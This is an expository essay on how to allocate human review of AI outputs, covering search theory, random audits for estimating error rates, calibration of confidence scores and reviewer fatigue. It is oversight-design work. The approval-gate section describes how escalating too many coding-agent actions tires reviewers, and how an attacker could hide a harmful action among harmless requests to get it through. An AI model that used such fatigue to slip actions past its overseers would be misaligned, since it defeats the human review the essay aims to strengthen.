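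Suppose three outputs are awaiting review and faults take five minutes to find on average (λ = 0.2). Output A has a 20% chance of a fault that would do 100 units of harm. Output B has a 2% chance of a fault that would do 1,000 units, and output C has a 50% chance of one that would do 10. The expected harm is 20 units each from A and B and 5 from C, or 45 in total. At the start, a minute spent on A or B prevents about 4 units of expected harm, and a minute on C prevents only about 1.

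| Plan for ten minutes | A | B | C | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search rule | 5 | 5 | 0 | 25.3 |
| Equal split | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 21.9 |
| Only the most harmful fault | 0 | 10 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Only the likeliest fault | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4.3 |

C gets no time because even after A and B have had five minutes each, another minute on either prevents about 1.5 units. Checking whichever output is most likely to be faulty does worst by far.

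C becomes worth checking once A and B have had about seven minutes each. After that, each extra minute should be split equally among the three outputs, in line with a theorem in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022). With twenty minutes, A and B therefore get about nine minutes each and C gets about two. This prevents 35.0 units of harm, compared with 33.1 when the twenty minutes are divided equally, so the choice of plan matters less when time is plentiful.

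### Slow checks, late starts and easy rejections

The order changes if some faults take longer to find than others. An output that is hard to check should get very little time when total review time is short, but a lot when it is long. Suppose output D has the same expected harm as A, but its faults take twenty minutes to find on average. The first minute on D prevents only about 1 unit of harm, so a reviewer who has just A and D to check, and less than seven minutes, should ignore D. With an hour, D should get about 42 minutes and A only 18, because the reviewer would probably have found a fault in A early.

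The simple rule also requires that the return on effort falls steadily from the first minute, a condition that Hong states. Reviewing often violates it, because people have to learn what an output is for before they can notice what is wrong with it. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes for twenty outputs like A. If the reviewer could start looking for problems immediately, spending half a minute on each output would prevent 38 units of harm. If each output takes two minutes to read first, half a minute on each prevents no harm. The best plan is to spend five minutes on each of two outputs, which prevents 18 units, and leave the other eighteen unchecked. If good summaries cut the reading time to half a minute, the reviewer would do best to check four outputs, which would prevent 26 units.

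So far the reviewer has accepted every output that shows no fault, but C is as likely to be faulty as not. If the loss from rejecting an acceptable C is less than 10 units, the reviewer should reject C unless they find proof that it is acceptable. The value of a minute spent on C then depends on the chance that it is acceptable and on the loss from wrongly rejecting it.

### Changing the plan as results come in

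People searching for a wreck can plan the whole search in advance and won't need to revise the plan as they go. The wreck is in only one place, so failing to find it in one area raises the probabilities of all the others by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

If faults in separate outputs are independent, a clean search of one gives no information about the others, so the reviewer has to update the fault probability for each output separately. After five minutes on each without finding a fault, the probability has fallen from 20% to 8.4% for A and from 2% to 0.75% for B. The remaining expected harm is then 8.4 units for A and 7.5 for B, so A should get slightly more time than the original plan allowed. If the reviewer finds no faults, the best division of the ten minutes is about 5.3 for A and 4.7 for B.

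Finding a fault changes the plan much more. Suppose the reviewer alternates between A and B and finds a fault in A after two minutes on each. Six minutes remain, and A needs no more review. The reviewer should spend the next five minutes on B and divide the last one between B and C.

Updating in this way prevents about half a unit more harm on average than the fixed plan. The gain is small because the reviewer finds a fault only about one time in seven, and the gain would be larger if faults were more common. If faults are independent, no other method does better, because the value of searching an output can only fall. The reviewer therefore never has a reason to search a less valuable output in the hope that its value will rise.

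### The price of review time

The value of a minute of review time is the harm it would prevent in its best other use. For the three outputs, the last minute of review prevents about 1.5 units of harm if the reviewer has ten minutes, 0.7 with twenty and 0.05 with an hour. This value also rises with the number of outputs. If the reviewer had ten minutes for twenty outputs like A, and none needed reading time, the last minute would prevent 3.6 units.

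Once a team knows the least harm that a minute of review should prevent, its members can consider each output separately and stop when another minute would prevent less. The search model in Iida (1984) similarly includes a cost for each unit of search time, and its reward for finding the target depends on the place. A company can also check whether it has divided the work well by comparing when reviewers stop. If one reviewer stops when another minute would prevent 3 units of harm, while an equally skilled colleague continues until it would prevent only 0.5, the first reviewer should hand some outputs to the second.

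The price also affects what to look for. Che and Mierendorff's model gives the following results for the earlier output that is 80% likely to be acceptable, with the same losses and detection rates.

| Price of a minute | Best course | Average time (minutes) | Expected cost, including mistakes | Chance of accepting a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proof search | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0% |
| 2 | fault search | 3.8 | 16.5 | 8.9% |
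| 3 | fault search | 1.7 | 19.2 | 14.1% |
| 5 | accept unchecked | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0% |

Proof search takes 8.4 minutes on average whatever the price of a minute, while fault search gets shorter as the price rises. At a price of 2, proof search would cost 16.8 on average, which makes it almost as good as fault search. Below about 1.9, proof search is better.

Scarcer review time therefore favors fault search, and eventually no search, for outputs that the reviewer expects to accept. At a price of 2, switching from proof search to fault search saves 4.6 minutes per output, but the reviewer then accepts a fault about 9% of the time. An organization that cannot tolerate this error rate needs more reviewers or fewer outputs.

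Scarcity has the opposite effect when an output is probably faulty. If the output is only 20% likely to be acceptable, a busy reviewer should look briefly for proof that it is acceptable and reject it if they find none.

### Choosing between two candidate solutions

Developers sometimes ask for two solutions to the same problem and keep only one. *Dynamic project selection* (Nikandrova and Pancs, 2018) models a company that must choose one of two projects and can investigate them before choosing. Each project is independently a success or a failure. Investigating a project may produce conclusive evidence that it is a success, and the project gradually looks worse while no such evidence appears. If one project is far ahead, or if both are almost certainly good or almost certainly bad, the company should choose at once. If the two look similar and their prospects are uncertain, it should investigate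 the favorite first and plan to investigate the other later. In other cases, it should investigate the less promising project and keep the favorite as a fallback.

Suppose one AI-written patch is 70% likely to work and a second is 50% likely to work. If a patch works, finding proof takes five minutes on average, and the developer has four minutes. Looking for proof that the first patch works is pointless, because even if the developer found none, that patch would still be more likely to work than the second. If the developer instead looks for proof that the second patch works, they will find it 28% of the time and switch to that patch. This raises the chance of ending up with a working patch from 70% to 78%.

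Nikandrova and Pancs show that their results also hold when an investigation can produce only bad news. The developer should then examine the favorite patch, because finding a fault in it would make them switch. If faults are as easy to find as proof that a patch works, four minutes of looking for them also raises the chance of a working patch to 78%. A developer who is short of time should therefore look for faults in the patch they prefer or for proof that the other one works.

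### Faults with a common cause

Faults are not always independent, since several outputs may come from the same model. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2021) studies someone who wants to learn a total from noisy information about its parts, which may be correlated. In one example, a governor estimates the number of cases in an epidemic by testing in different cities.

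Under fairly weak conditions on the initial beliefs, the governor should begin with the city most informative about the total. They should add other cities at times they can work out in advance, and end by testing all of them in constant proportions. The best plan does not depend on what the tests show or on when the governor stops testing.

A reviewer can learn more by checking a source that is correlated with others than by checking the most uncertain one. Suppose a company wants to estimate the combined quality of three agents, two of which run on the same model. The uncertainty about each of these two, measured as a variance, is 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The third agent is unrelated to them and has a variance of 1.5. Checking either of the first two initially reduces the uncertainty about the combined quality 44% faster than checking the third, because the reviewer learns about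 both agents at once.

This model suits a reviewer who is gradually forming an impression of overall quality. It is less suitable for finding individual faults, because finding one should change the plan. Suppose the same agent produced A and B, and that B is faulty 6% of the time when A is faulty and 1% of the time when A is not. The overall probability that B is faulty is still 2%. But if the reviewer finds a fault in A, a minute on B becomes three times as valuable, preventing about 12 units of harm instead of 4. So even though A and B looked equally valuable, the reviewer should start with A, because it is ten times as likely to contain a fault, and finding one would be a reason to check B next.

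### Which parts of an output need a person?

The same reasoning applies within a single output. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Should Humans Step In?* which parts of an AI's assessment people should redo. They had a language model assess about 3,400 papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference, on ten aspects of quality. They then replaced the model's assessments of a few aspects with human ones and predicted each paper's final review score from the combined assessments.

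The value of asking a person about an aspect depends on how much that aspect matters to the final score and how uncertain it remains after the AI assessment. In a linear model where the remaining uncertainties about different aspects are unrelated, this value is the square of the aspect's weight times its remaining variance. If soundness had twice the weight of clarity and both were equally uncertain, a human opinion on soundness would be worth four times as much. If the AI system already assesses an aspect as people would, that aspect is not worth a reviewer's time, however important it is.

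With 20–30% of the human information, the predictions were about as good as with full human review, and far better than with the AI assessments alone. Simple rules based on linear models did as well as more complicated ones. A company might therefore get most of the benefit by having people check the same few aspects every time.

However, Tan and colleagues treat the human assessments as correct and measure success by how well the predictions match reviewers' scores. Their results therefore show how to reproduce human judgment with less effort, but not how many real errors a shorter review would miss. A rare but serious error might have little effect on an average score.

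### When there is too little review to reach a target

Dividing review time well cannot always make up for a shortage of it. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates the smallest share of outputs that people must review to reach a quality target. If *s* is the share of outputs that the agent gets right, *r* the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *T* the target, the minimum is

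(T − s) / ((1 − s)·r).

If an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers correct 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, they must check at least 85% of the outputs to reach a target of 80% correct.

The formula assumes that the outputs people review are no more likely to be faulty than the rest. If a perfect risk score sent reviewers only faulty outputs, they would reach the same target by reviewing 38% of all outputs, less than half as many as the formula requires.

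Azevedo also proposes a rule for dividing the work that agents do under human oversight among kinds of task. Each kind should get a share proportional to s·√(s(1 − s)), where s is how often the agent is right. The share is largest when s is about 75%. It is smaller when the agent is much weaker, because most of its work needs redoing, and when it is much stronger, because reviewers rarely find an error. The formula follows from the assumption that the burden of oversight grows with the square of the amount of work overseen.

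But the rule ignores differences in harm. Tasks like B, which the agent gets right 98% of the time, would get about half the share that tasks like C get, even though a fault in B does a hundred times as much damage. Azevedo's evidence comes from simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, so it does not show that this rule works better than the search rule in practice.

To estimate fault probabilities, a company has to record how often the agent was wrong before anyone corrected its work. In one of Azevedo's examples, an agent is right 67% of the time and reviewers correct 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. A company that judged the agent by the finished work would put its error rate at 10% instead of 33%. It might then cut back the review that had raised accuracy from 67% to 90%.

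### When the risk estimates are wrong

Suppose the reviewer of A, B and C believes that the chance of a fault in B is 0.2%, when it is really 2%. Following the search rule, they would spend about 8.5 minutes on A, 1.5 on C and none on B. This would prevent 17.6 units of harm, compared with 25.3 if the estimate were right. An equal split would prevent 21.9, so a single wrong estimate can make the rule worse than ignoring risk.

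Hong shows that the classical theory has the same problem. The standard search plan maximizes the chance of detection according to the searcher's own beliefs. If the target is somewhere the searcher thought unlikely, another plan may be more likely to find it at every moment. Given unlimited time, the standard plan will almost certainly find the target anyway, so wrong beliefs do the most damage when time is short.

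When estimates conflict, search planners often average them and plan from the result, but Hong shows that it can be better to make a separate plan from each estimate and average the plans. The better method can depend on which estimate is right. For example, one tool might estimate a 2% chance of a fault in B and another 0.2%. If the first is right, averaging the estimates prevents 24.6 units of harm and averaging the plans prevents 23.4. If the second is right, averaging the estimates prevents 15.6 units and averaging the plans prevents 16.3.

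Risk scores may rank outputs in the wrong order, or they may rank them correctly but be too high or too low. A correct order is enough when all faults are equally harmful and equally easy to find, because the reviewer can start at the top of the list. When harms differ, the reviewer has to multiply each fault's probability by its harm, so the scores must also be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the outputs with a score of 20% are faulty. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) recommends checking calibration before choosing the score above which outputs go to a person.

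In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order matters. They gave 16 AI agents 750 audit questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence in each answer. Low-confidence answers went to human review, which they assumed would produce the right answer 90% of the time. For each agent, they used half of the cases to find the confidence threshold that met a target with the least review, then tested that threshold on the other half.

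Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on the cases in the first half, with 72.8% right for the one running on GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for the one running on Claude Sonnet 5. But to meet the same target of 76% right answers after review, humans had to review 39.2% of the GPT-5.4 agent's cases and only 29.6% of the Sonnet 5 agent's.

The difference lay in how well each agent's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues measured this by the probability that an agent is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.68 for Sonnet 5 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4, where 0.5 would be no better than chance. Their figures imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. Across all 16 agents, accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of the confidence scores, so a company cannot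 infer one from the other.

Even these weak scores reduced the amount of review needed compared with random selection. Chatrath and colleagues added a safety margin of five percentage points when they chose the confidence levels. To reach the resulting 81% through random review, a person would have had to check nearly half of either agent's cases. Using Sonnet 5's scores lowered that share by about 19 percentage points, and using GPT-5.4's lowered it by about 8.

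Scores that order cases well can still lead to more review if they are too coarse. The agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and none of them met the target plus the margin without sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's scores separated right answers from wrong ones better. Yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest available confidence level produced 87.4% right answers, far more than the target required. Comparisons at a single target can therefore mislead, and Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

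The results also depend on the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which Chatrath and colleagues did not test with real reviewers. When risk scores are better, reviewers can be less accurate and the target can still be met. At the confidence levels already chosen, reviewers would have to be right on only 68% of the cases they received for Sonnet 5 to meet the target, compared with about 81% for GPT-5.4.

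## How much checking should go to learning how often the AI errs?

To divide review time well, a company needs to know how often each kind of output is faulty, and it can only learn this by checking outputs. Some of those checks have to be random, because checks of the riskiest outputs give no information about the rest. The random share can be small, but never zero, where the company already has a long record, and it should be larger for a new model or a new kind of task.

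### Why targeted review cannot measure the error rate

Suppose a company's AI agent produces 1,000 outputs in a week, and a risk score marks 100 of them as risky. Reviewers check all 100 and find 20 faults. They now know that 20% of the risky outputs were faulty, but the other 900 could contain no faults or 200. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), a study of how to combine AI and human readings of administrative texts, states formally that if people read only the largest or the most uncertain texts, no method gives an unbiased estimate for the unread ones without further assumptions. The usual assumption is that the risk score is right about the unchecked outputs, but that is what the company needs to test.

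Now suppose the reviewers also check 90 of the other 900, chosen at random, and find 3 faults. Each of the 900 had a one in ten chance of being checked, so each fault found there counts as ten. The estimated total is 20 + 3 × 10 = 50 faults, or 5% of all outputs. Statisticians call this weighting Horvitz-Thompson estimation. The estimate is right on average, however bad the risk score is, as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance of being checked.

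In this example, an estimated 30 of the 50 faults are in outputs that the score marked as safe. A score built from past faults can easily miss a new kind. Targeted review then misses it too, so the score looks reliable in the company's records. A random audit can pick up an output with such a fault, although the reviewer still has to recognize it.

Outputs can be selected at random with different chances of being checked. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, the best chance of reading a text is proportional to the money at stake times √(f(1 − f)), where *f* is the predicted probability that the text has the label being counted. If the same rule is applied to faults and the stakes are equal, an output that is 50% likely to be faulty is about five times as likely to be checked as one that is 1% likely to be faulty. The estimate remains unbiased because the safer output still has some chance of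 being checked.

### How many checks does a rare fault need?

If the true fault rate is *p*, the probability that *n* random checks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a reviewer who has found no fault in *n* checks can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons, who might otherwise take zero complications in a small group of patients as proof of safety. They advise using it for samples of more than 30 cases.

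Thirty clean checks therefore show only that the fault rate is below about 10%, and 300 show that it is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, a company needs about 3,000 clean checks, which take 150 hours at three minutes each. If one of the 3,000 outputs is faulty, the checks show only that the rate is below about 0.16%.

The formula also assumes that a check finds every fault. If reviewers catch only 63% of them, as in the earlier ten-minute check, the company needs about 4,750 clean checks for the same bound.

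Detecting that a problem exists takes far fewer checks than showing that it is rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits that test whether researchers understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. If a quarter of the projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 45 audits to have even a 90% chance. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to rely more on warning signs when failures are rare, but still to choose some projects at random to track trends.

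### Neyman's rule

A company usually wants to know the fault rate for several kinds of output, and some rates take more checks to estimate than others. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide the checks. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, credits him with laying the foundations of probability sampling and introducing the idea of an optimal sample.

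Let *w* be the importance of an accurate estimate for one kind of output, *A* the variance of the results from one check to the next, and *c* the cost of a check. The number of checks should be proportional to

√(w·A / c).

If two kinds of output have variances of 0.04 and 0.16, their fault rates are about 4% and 20%. When both kinds are equally important and take equally long to check, Neyman's rule divides 300 checks in proportion to the square roots of the variances, 0.2 and 0.4, which gives 100 checks to the first kind and 200 to the second. The variance of each estimated fault rate is that kind's variance divided by its number of checks, and the two add up to 0.0004 + 0.0008 = 0.0012. An even split gives 0.00133 and would need 333 checks to reach 0.0012, so Neyman's rule needs 10% fewer checks.

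The saving shrinks quickly as the two kinds become more alike. With fault rates of 10% and 20%, it would be only 2%. Differences in checking time can also cancel differences in variance. If a check of the second kind took four times as long as one of the first, the two kinds should get equal numbers of checks.

Neyman's rule is meant for estimating how often the AI errs, so it divides checks differently from the search rule for catching harm. If faults in both kinds of output did equal damage and were equally easy to find, a reviewer following the search rule would start with the outputs that are 20% likely to be faulty and might never reach the safer kind, which gets a third of the checks under Neyman's rule.

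Nobody knows the variances before checking, but a reviewer can estimate them from a small pilot and divide the remaining checks accordingly. In *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026) calculate how large the pilot must be for this to do at least as well as an even split. For normally distributed measurements with the two variances above, ten pilot checks of each kind are enough.

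However, faults do not follow a normal curve. Ten checks of the kind of output with a 4% fault rate would find no fault about two times in three, and the estimated variance would then be zero. A company that applied the rule literally would then stop checking that kind.

### Learning where the checks are needed

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, offer a way to learn the variances while spending the budget. They consider a company that has cheap AI answers to many questions and can buy a limited number of human answers, or labels, to correct them. For each question, the company wants to know the average human answer. It starts from the average AI answer over a large group of people and adds a correction from the smaller group for which it also has human answers:

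estimate = λ·(average AI answer in the large group) + average of (human answer − λ·AI answer) in the small group.

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1, not the detection rate of earlier sections. It is close to 1 when the AI answers track the human ones well, and 0 when they are useless. The question's difficulty, *A*, is the variance of the differences in the second part when λ is set to its best value. If the large group is big enough, the variance of the estimate is *A* divided by the number of human labels, so Neyman's rule gives the ideal allocation.

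The policy that Ye and colleagues propose first buys three labels for every question. It then gives each further label to the question with the highest value of

w·(estimated A + bonus) / (c·n²),

where *n* is the number of labels the question already has. Without the bonus, this is roughly how much one more label would reduce the error for its price. For example, if two equally important questions have ten labels each and difficulties of 4 and 1, the next label is worth 0.04 on the first and 0.01 on the other. The bonus is larger for questions with few labels, which protects a question that looked easy only by luck. Every label improves an estimate and also shows how difficult the question is. For a version of the policy with a more cautious bonus, Ye and colleagues prove that the gap to the ideal allocation shrinks almost as fast as the square of the budget grows.

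They first tested the policy on simulated data, with 100 questions and 2,000 labels. Its expected error was 3.4% above that of the ideal allocation, compared with 36.4% for an even split that used the same AI correction. The policy matched the even split's accuracy with 22.7% fewer labels.

The gain was much smaller on real data. Ye and colleagues used a survey of more than 2,000 people with 68 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1-mini had predicted each person's answers from a profile. To match the accuracy of an even split of 1,000 labels, the policy needed 1.1% more labels. It saved 2.5% of labels at a budget of 2,000 and 4.5% at 4,000.

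One reason is that even the ideal allocation would have saved only 7.7% to 9.3% of the labels. The hardest question was ten times as difficult as the easiest, but the ideal number of labels grows with the square root of difficulty, so it needed only about three times as many, and most questions differed by less than that. The AI predictions also differed little between questions. For 21 of them, the model predicted the same answer for everyone. Ignoring the predictions and allocating labels by the variance of the human answers alone would have raised the error just 0.24% above the ideal allocation's.

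The policy also lost accuracy because it used the same labels to estimate the answers and to choose which question to label next. This mattered most for the 25 questions with only two possible answers. If the first few people happened to agree, the question looked easy, and the policy switched to other questions while its estimate was still wrong. With fewer than about 1,650 labels in total, or 24 per question, dividing them evenly among the questions was more accurate.

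The policy did better when Ye and colleagues made the questions less alike. When the questions differed in importance, its error was 3% to 15% lower than an even split's. When importance, cost and difficulty varied together, it was up to 40% lower. When all the questions were equally difficult, the even split was nearly ideal and the policy did about 5% worse.

Fault review resembles the questions that caused trouble, because an output is either faulty or acceptable and faults are often rare. A company should therefore start with an even split and change it only after a few dozen checks of each kind of output. It can also avoid estimates of zero by adding one imaginary fault and one imaginary acceptable output to the count for each kind. Ten clean checks then give an estimated fault rate of 1 in 12. Neyman's rule will probably help most by accounting for differences in importance, because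 the harm from a fault can vary a thousandfold between kinds of output, while the variance of a yes-or-no result cannot exceed 0.25.

### When copies of one model share a fault

When outputs of the same model share faults, the reviewer has a reason to explore, which means checking outputs in order to learn, even if those checks are likely to catch few errors right away.

A company has 500 outputs of a new kind, all from the same model, and expects 2% of them to be faulty. If the faults are independent, one check prevents 0.02 faults on average. If instead there is a 5% chance that the model has a systematic problem with this kind of task, in which case 40% of the outputs are faulty, and otherwise none are, the expected rate is still 2%. But finding one fault now exposes about 200, which the company can prevent by withdrawing the whole set and correcting the instructions. The first check therefore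 prevents 4 faults on average, 200 times as many as when faults are independent.

Five checks would reveal the misunderstanding 92% of the time if it existed. If all five were clean, its probability would fall from 5% to 0.4%, and a sixth check would prevent only about 0.3 faults. So it makes sense to make a few checks on every new kind of task, and again after every change of model, rather than many on one kind.

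Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, use a similar idea in a model of tax audits. They assume that one formula links the entries on a tax return to the amount misreported. Each audit improves the estimate of that formula, which improves the predictions for unaudited returns.

Shared faults can also make the 3/*n* bound too low. Suppose a reviewer draws 300 sessions at random and checks ten outputs in each. If a fault always affects a whole session, the 3,000 checks provide only as much information as 300 independent ones, so finding no fault would show that the rate is below 1%, not 0.1%. The reviewer can avoid this problem by drawing individual outputs at random from all sessions. Either way, the result applies only to the set of outputs sampled, and the next version of the model may have a different fault rate.

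### Catching faults today or measuring the rate

Random checks reduce the number of faults that reviewers catch today. If the developer in the first example moved two of the 20 checks from risky actions to randomly drawn routine ones, the expected number of faults caught would fall from 4 to 3.6.

Henderson and colleagues measured this conflict with US tax data from 2006 to 2014. For each year, their algorithms chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit, then estimated the average amount misreported across the full set. The researchers knew the true average because the tax authority had already audited every return in the data. They repeated each test 20 times on different subsets.

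| How the algorithm chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest predicted misreporting | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| the same, with a tenth chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| by chance, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and the spread is their standard deviation across the repeated tests. Both mixed methods recovered about as much tax as pure targeting; the differences between the first three rows are within the margin of error. Choosing a tenth of the returns at random cut the bias by more than half.

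Henderson and colleagues prefer the method in the third row, because public agencies often need estimates that are provably unbiased. But its large spread means any single estimate could be far off. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 31% for that method and 10% for the one in the second row, which uses a statistical model to fill in the unaudited returns. A company might therefore use the second row's method for its own planning and the third row's for figures it has to defend to a regulator. Guaranteeing every risk group a minimum chance of selection can reduce the spread. With such a minimum, the best versions recovered 3.2 times as much tax as random selection, with 1.7 times the variance.

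Another approach puts both aims into one formula. In *Trading off rewards and errors in multi-armed bandits*, Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues (2017) let the designer choose how much weight to give immediate reward and how much to give accurate estimates. They prove that balancing the two is not fundamentally harder than pursuing either alone. Lin and colleagues use a similar formula and find that the ideal share of exploration is inversely proportional to the cube root of the total number of choices. If the number of choices grows a thousandfold, the share should fall to a tenth, while the number of exploratory choices still grows a hundredfold.

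Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, find the same cube root in a problem closer to AI review. A company wants to check as few outputs as possible while leaving no more than a chosen share of the faults unreviewed. It learns of a fault only if it checks the output. Gibbs and colleagues prove that if the share of random checks falls with the cube root of the number of outputs, the results approach the best possible ones about as fast as any method can guarantee.

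Their simplest method checks every output whose confidence score is below a threshold, spot-checks the rest with a fixed probability, and adjusts the threshold each time it finds a fault. Suppose the company is willing to miss 10% of faults and spot-checks 5% of the confident outputs. Because only one in 20 confident outputs is checked, a fault found in a spot check represents about 20 faults, so it raises the threshold and brings more outputs under review. A fault found below the threshold shows that the regular checks are working, so it lowers the threshold, but only by 1/170 as much.

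This method keeps the share of faults that escape review near its target even when the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores mean more checking. The guarantee is weak when faults are rare. With typical settings, the share could miss its target by up to 4 percentage points after 1,000 faults and by up to 40 points after 100. For such cases, Gibbs and colleagues suggest limiting escaped faults as a share of all outputs instead. They assume that reviewers catch every fault in the outputs they check.

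The number of random checks a company can make also depends on how many people pool their results. A developer who makes two random checks a day would need 1,500 working days to make the 3,000 clean checks needed to bound a fault rate at 0.1%, and the agent would have changed many times by then. At the same pace, 300 developers who use the same version of the agent for similar work could combine their results and finish in five days.

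## What changes when reviewers tire or rarely find a fault?

In the models so far, a reviewer finds faults at a constant rate. In practice, people find fewer faults as they tire, and they miss more of them when faults are rare. They also have little reason to check carefully when the AI is almost always right. A check that finds no fault is therefore weaker evidence that the output is sound than it is in these models. For instance, if fatigue halves a detection rate of 0.1 per minute, ten minutes of review without finding a fault lower the probability of one from 10% to 6.3%, rather than to 3.9%.

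The most promising remedies are to send reviewers fewer routine outputs and to plant known faults among the real faults. Both have drawbacks. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly people tire when reviewing AI outputs.

### How fast do reviewers tire?

Psychologists call the decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces research on it to Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which people detected fewer brief signals the longer they watched. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically comes within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

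Those experiments mostly used signals that soon vanish. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical images, by contrast, stay on the screen until the reader moves on. Code and text do too, so radiologists are a closer comparison. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a 1997 study of mammogram readers whose correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings.

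A tired reviewer may be less able to tell faulty outputs from acceptable ones, or may be more reluctant to flag a fault. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites work that attributes much of the decline in performance to reluctance and low motivation. If that is right, feedback or pay might help as much as rest.

### When more escalation lets more harm through

Turan's study of approval gates shows how fatigue could change the advice on which actions to escalate. Turan labeled 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge: 42 as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model scored the risk of each action, and the gate escalated those that scored above a threshold. Allowing an action that needed approval was penalized a tenth as much as allowing one that should have been blocked.

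The risk scores were poor at separating safe from dangerous actions. With a tireless reviewer, the cheapest policy was therefore to escalate almost everything. Turan then assumed that the reviewer's reliability depends on the number of actions already reviewed, *ℓ*, and on a capacity *C*:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each action reviewed, until it reaches 20% after 65 actions.

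| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action does worse because the reviewer uses up attention on safe actions and is exhausted when the dangerous ones arrive. An attacker could exploit this by burying a harmful action among harmless requests.

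Turan chose the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the advice depends heavily on how steep the curve is. Suppose the gate escalates everything except one early action. Escalating that one too would move every later action one place back, to a slightly more tired reviewer. The resulting loss equals the total drop in reliability over the session times the share of later actions that are dangerous. In the simulation with a capacity of 25, reliability drops by 80 percentage points and two-thirds of the actions are dangerous. The loss is therefore about 0.53 dangerous actions, so escalating the early action is worthwhile only if it is more than 53% likely to be dangerous. With the mammogram readers' drop of 12 points, the threshold would be about 10%.

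The result also depends on the order of review. An agent waiting for approval cannot continue without an answer, so the reviewer reviews actions in the order they arrive. If the reviewer could start with the riskiest actions, routine ones would not tire them before an important decision. In Turan's model, escalating more actions would then never let more danger through.

What counts as dangerous is uncertain. Turan used a language model to simulate three reviewers, whose agreement had a Fleiss' κ of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious and pragmatic reviewers agreed least, scoring 0.42 on a similar measure for pairs. The majority verdict matched Turan's own label for 74% of the actions. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the simulated ones.

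### Matching outputs to reviewers

Researchers had already studied limited capacity and fatigue in work on learning to defer, which means training a system to decide which cases to hand to a person. The simplest methods send each case to whoever is most likely to get it right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) explains why this fails when people have limited time. If one fraud analyst is better than the rest at everything, the system sends that analyst every case, even though they should handle only the hardest ones.

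Suppose a team has one easy and one hard output to check, and two reviewers with time for one each. The senior reviewer would catch a fault in the easy output 95% of the time and in the hard one 80% of the time. The junior reviewer would do so 90% and 50% of the time. If each output has one fault, giving the hard output to the senior reviewer catches 1.7 faults on average, while the opposite assignment catches 1.45. The senior reviewer should therefore take the hard output, even though they are also better than the junior reviewer at checking the easy one.

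*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) proposes DeCCaF, a method that does this on a larger scale. It learns how likely each person is to err on each case, then assigns all the cases together without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The tests used fraud detection with simulated experts. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) provides a dataset for such tests, with 50 simulated fraud analysts and 300 test scenarios.

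DeCCaF limits how much work each person gets, but assumes that their accuracy stays constant until they reach the limit. Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, drops that assumption. Their simulated reviewer's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls, slowly at first and then faster, before leveling off. FALCON bases each decision on the case and on how many cases the person has already handled. It learns by trial and error when to use the person, who can be given no more than a set share of the cases. It may therefore send a hard case to a fresh reviewer but leave a similar one to the AI late in the session.

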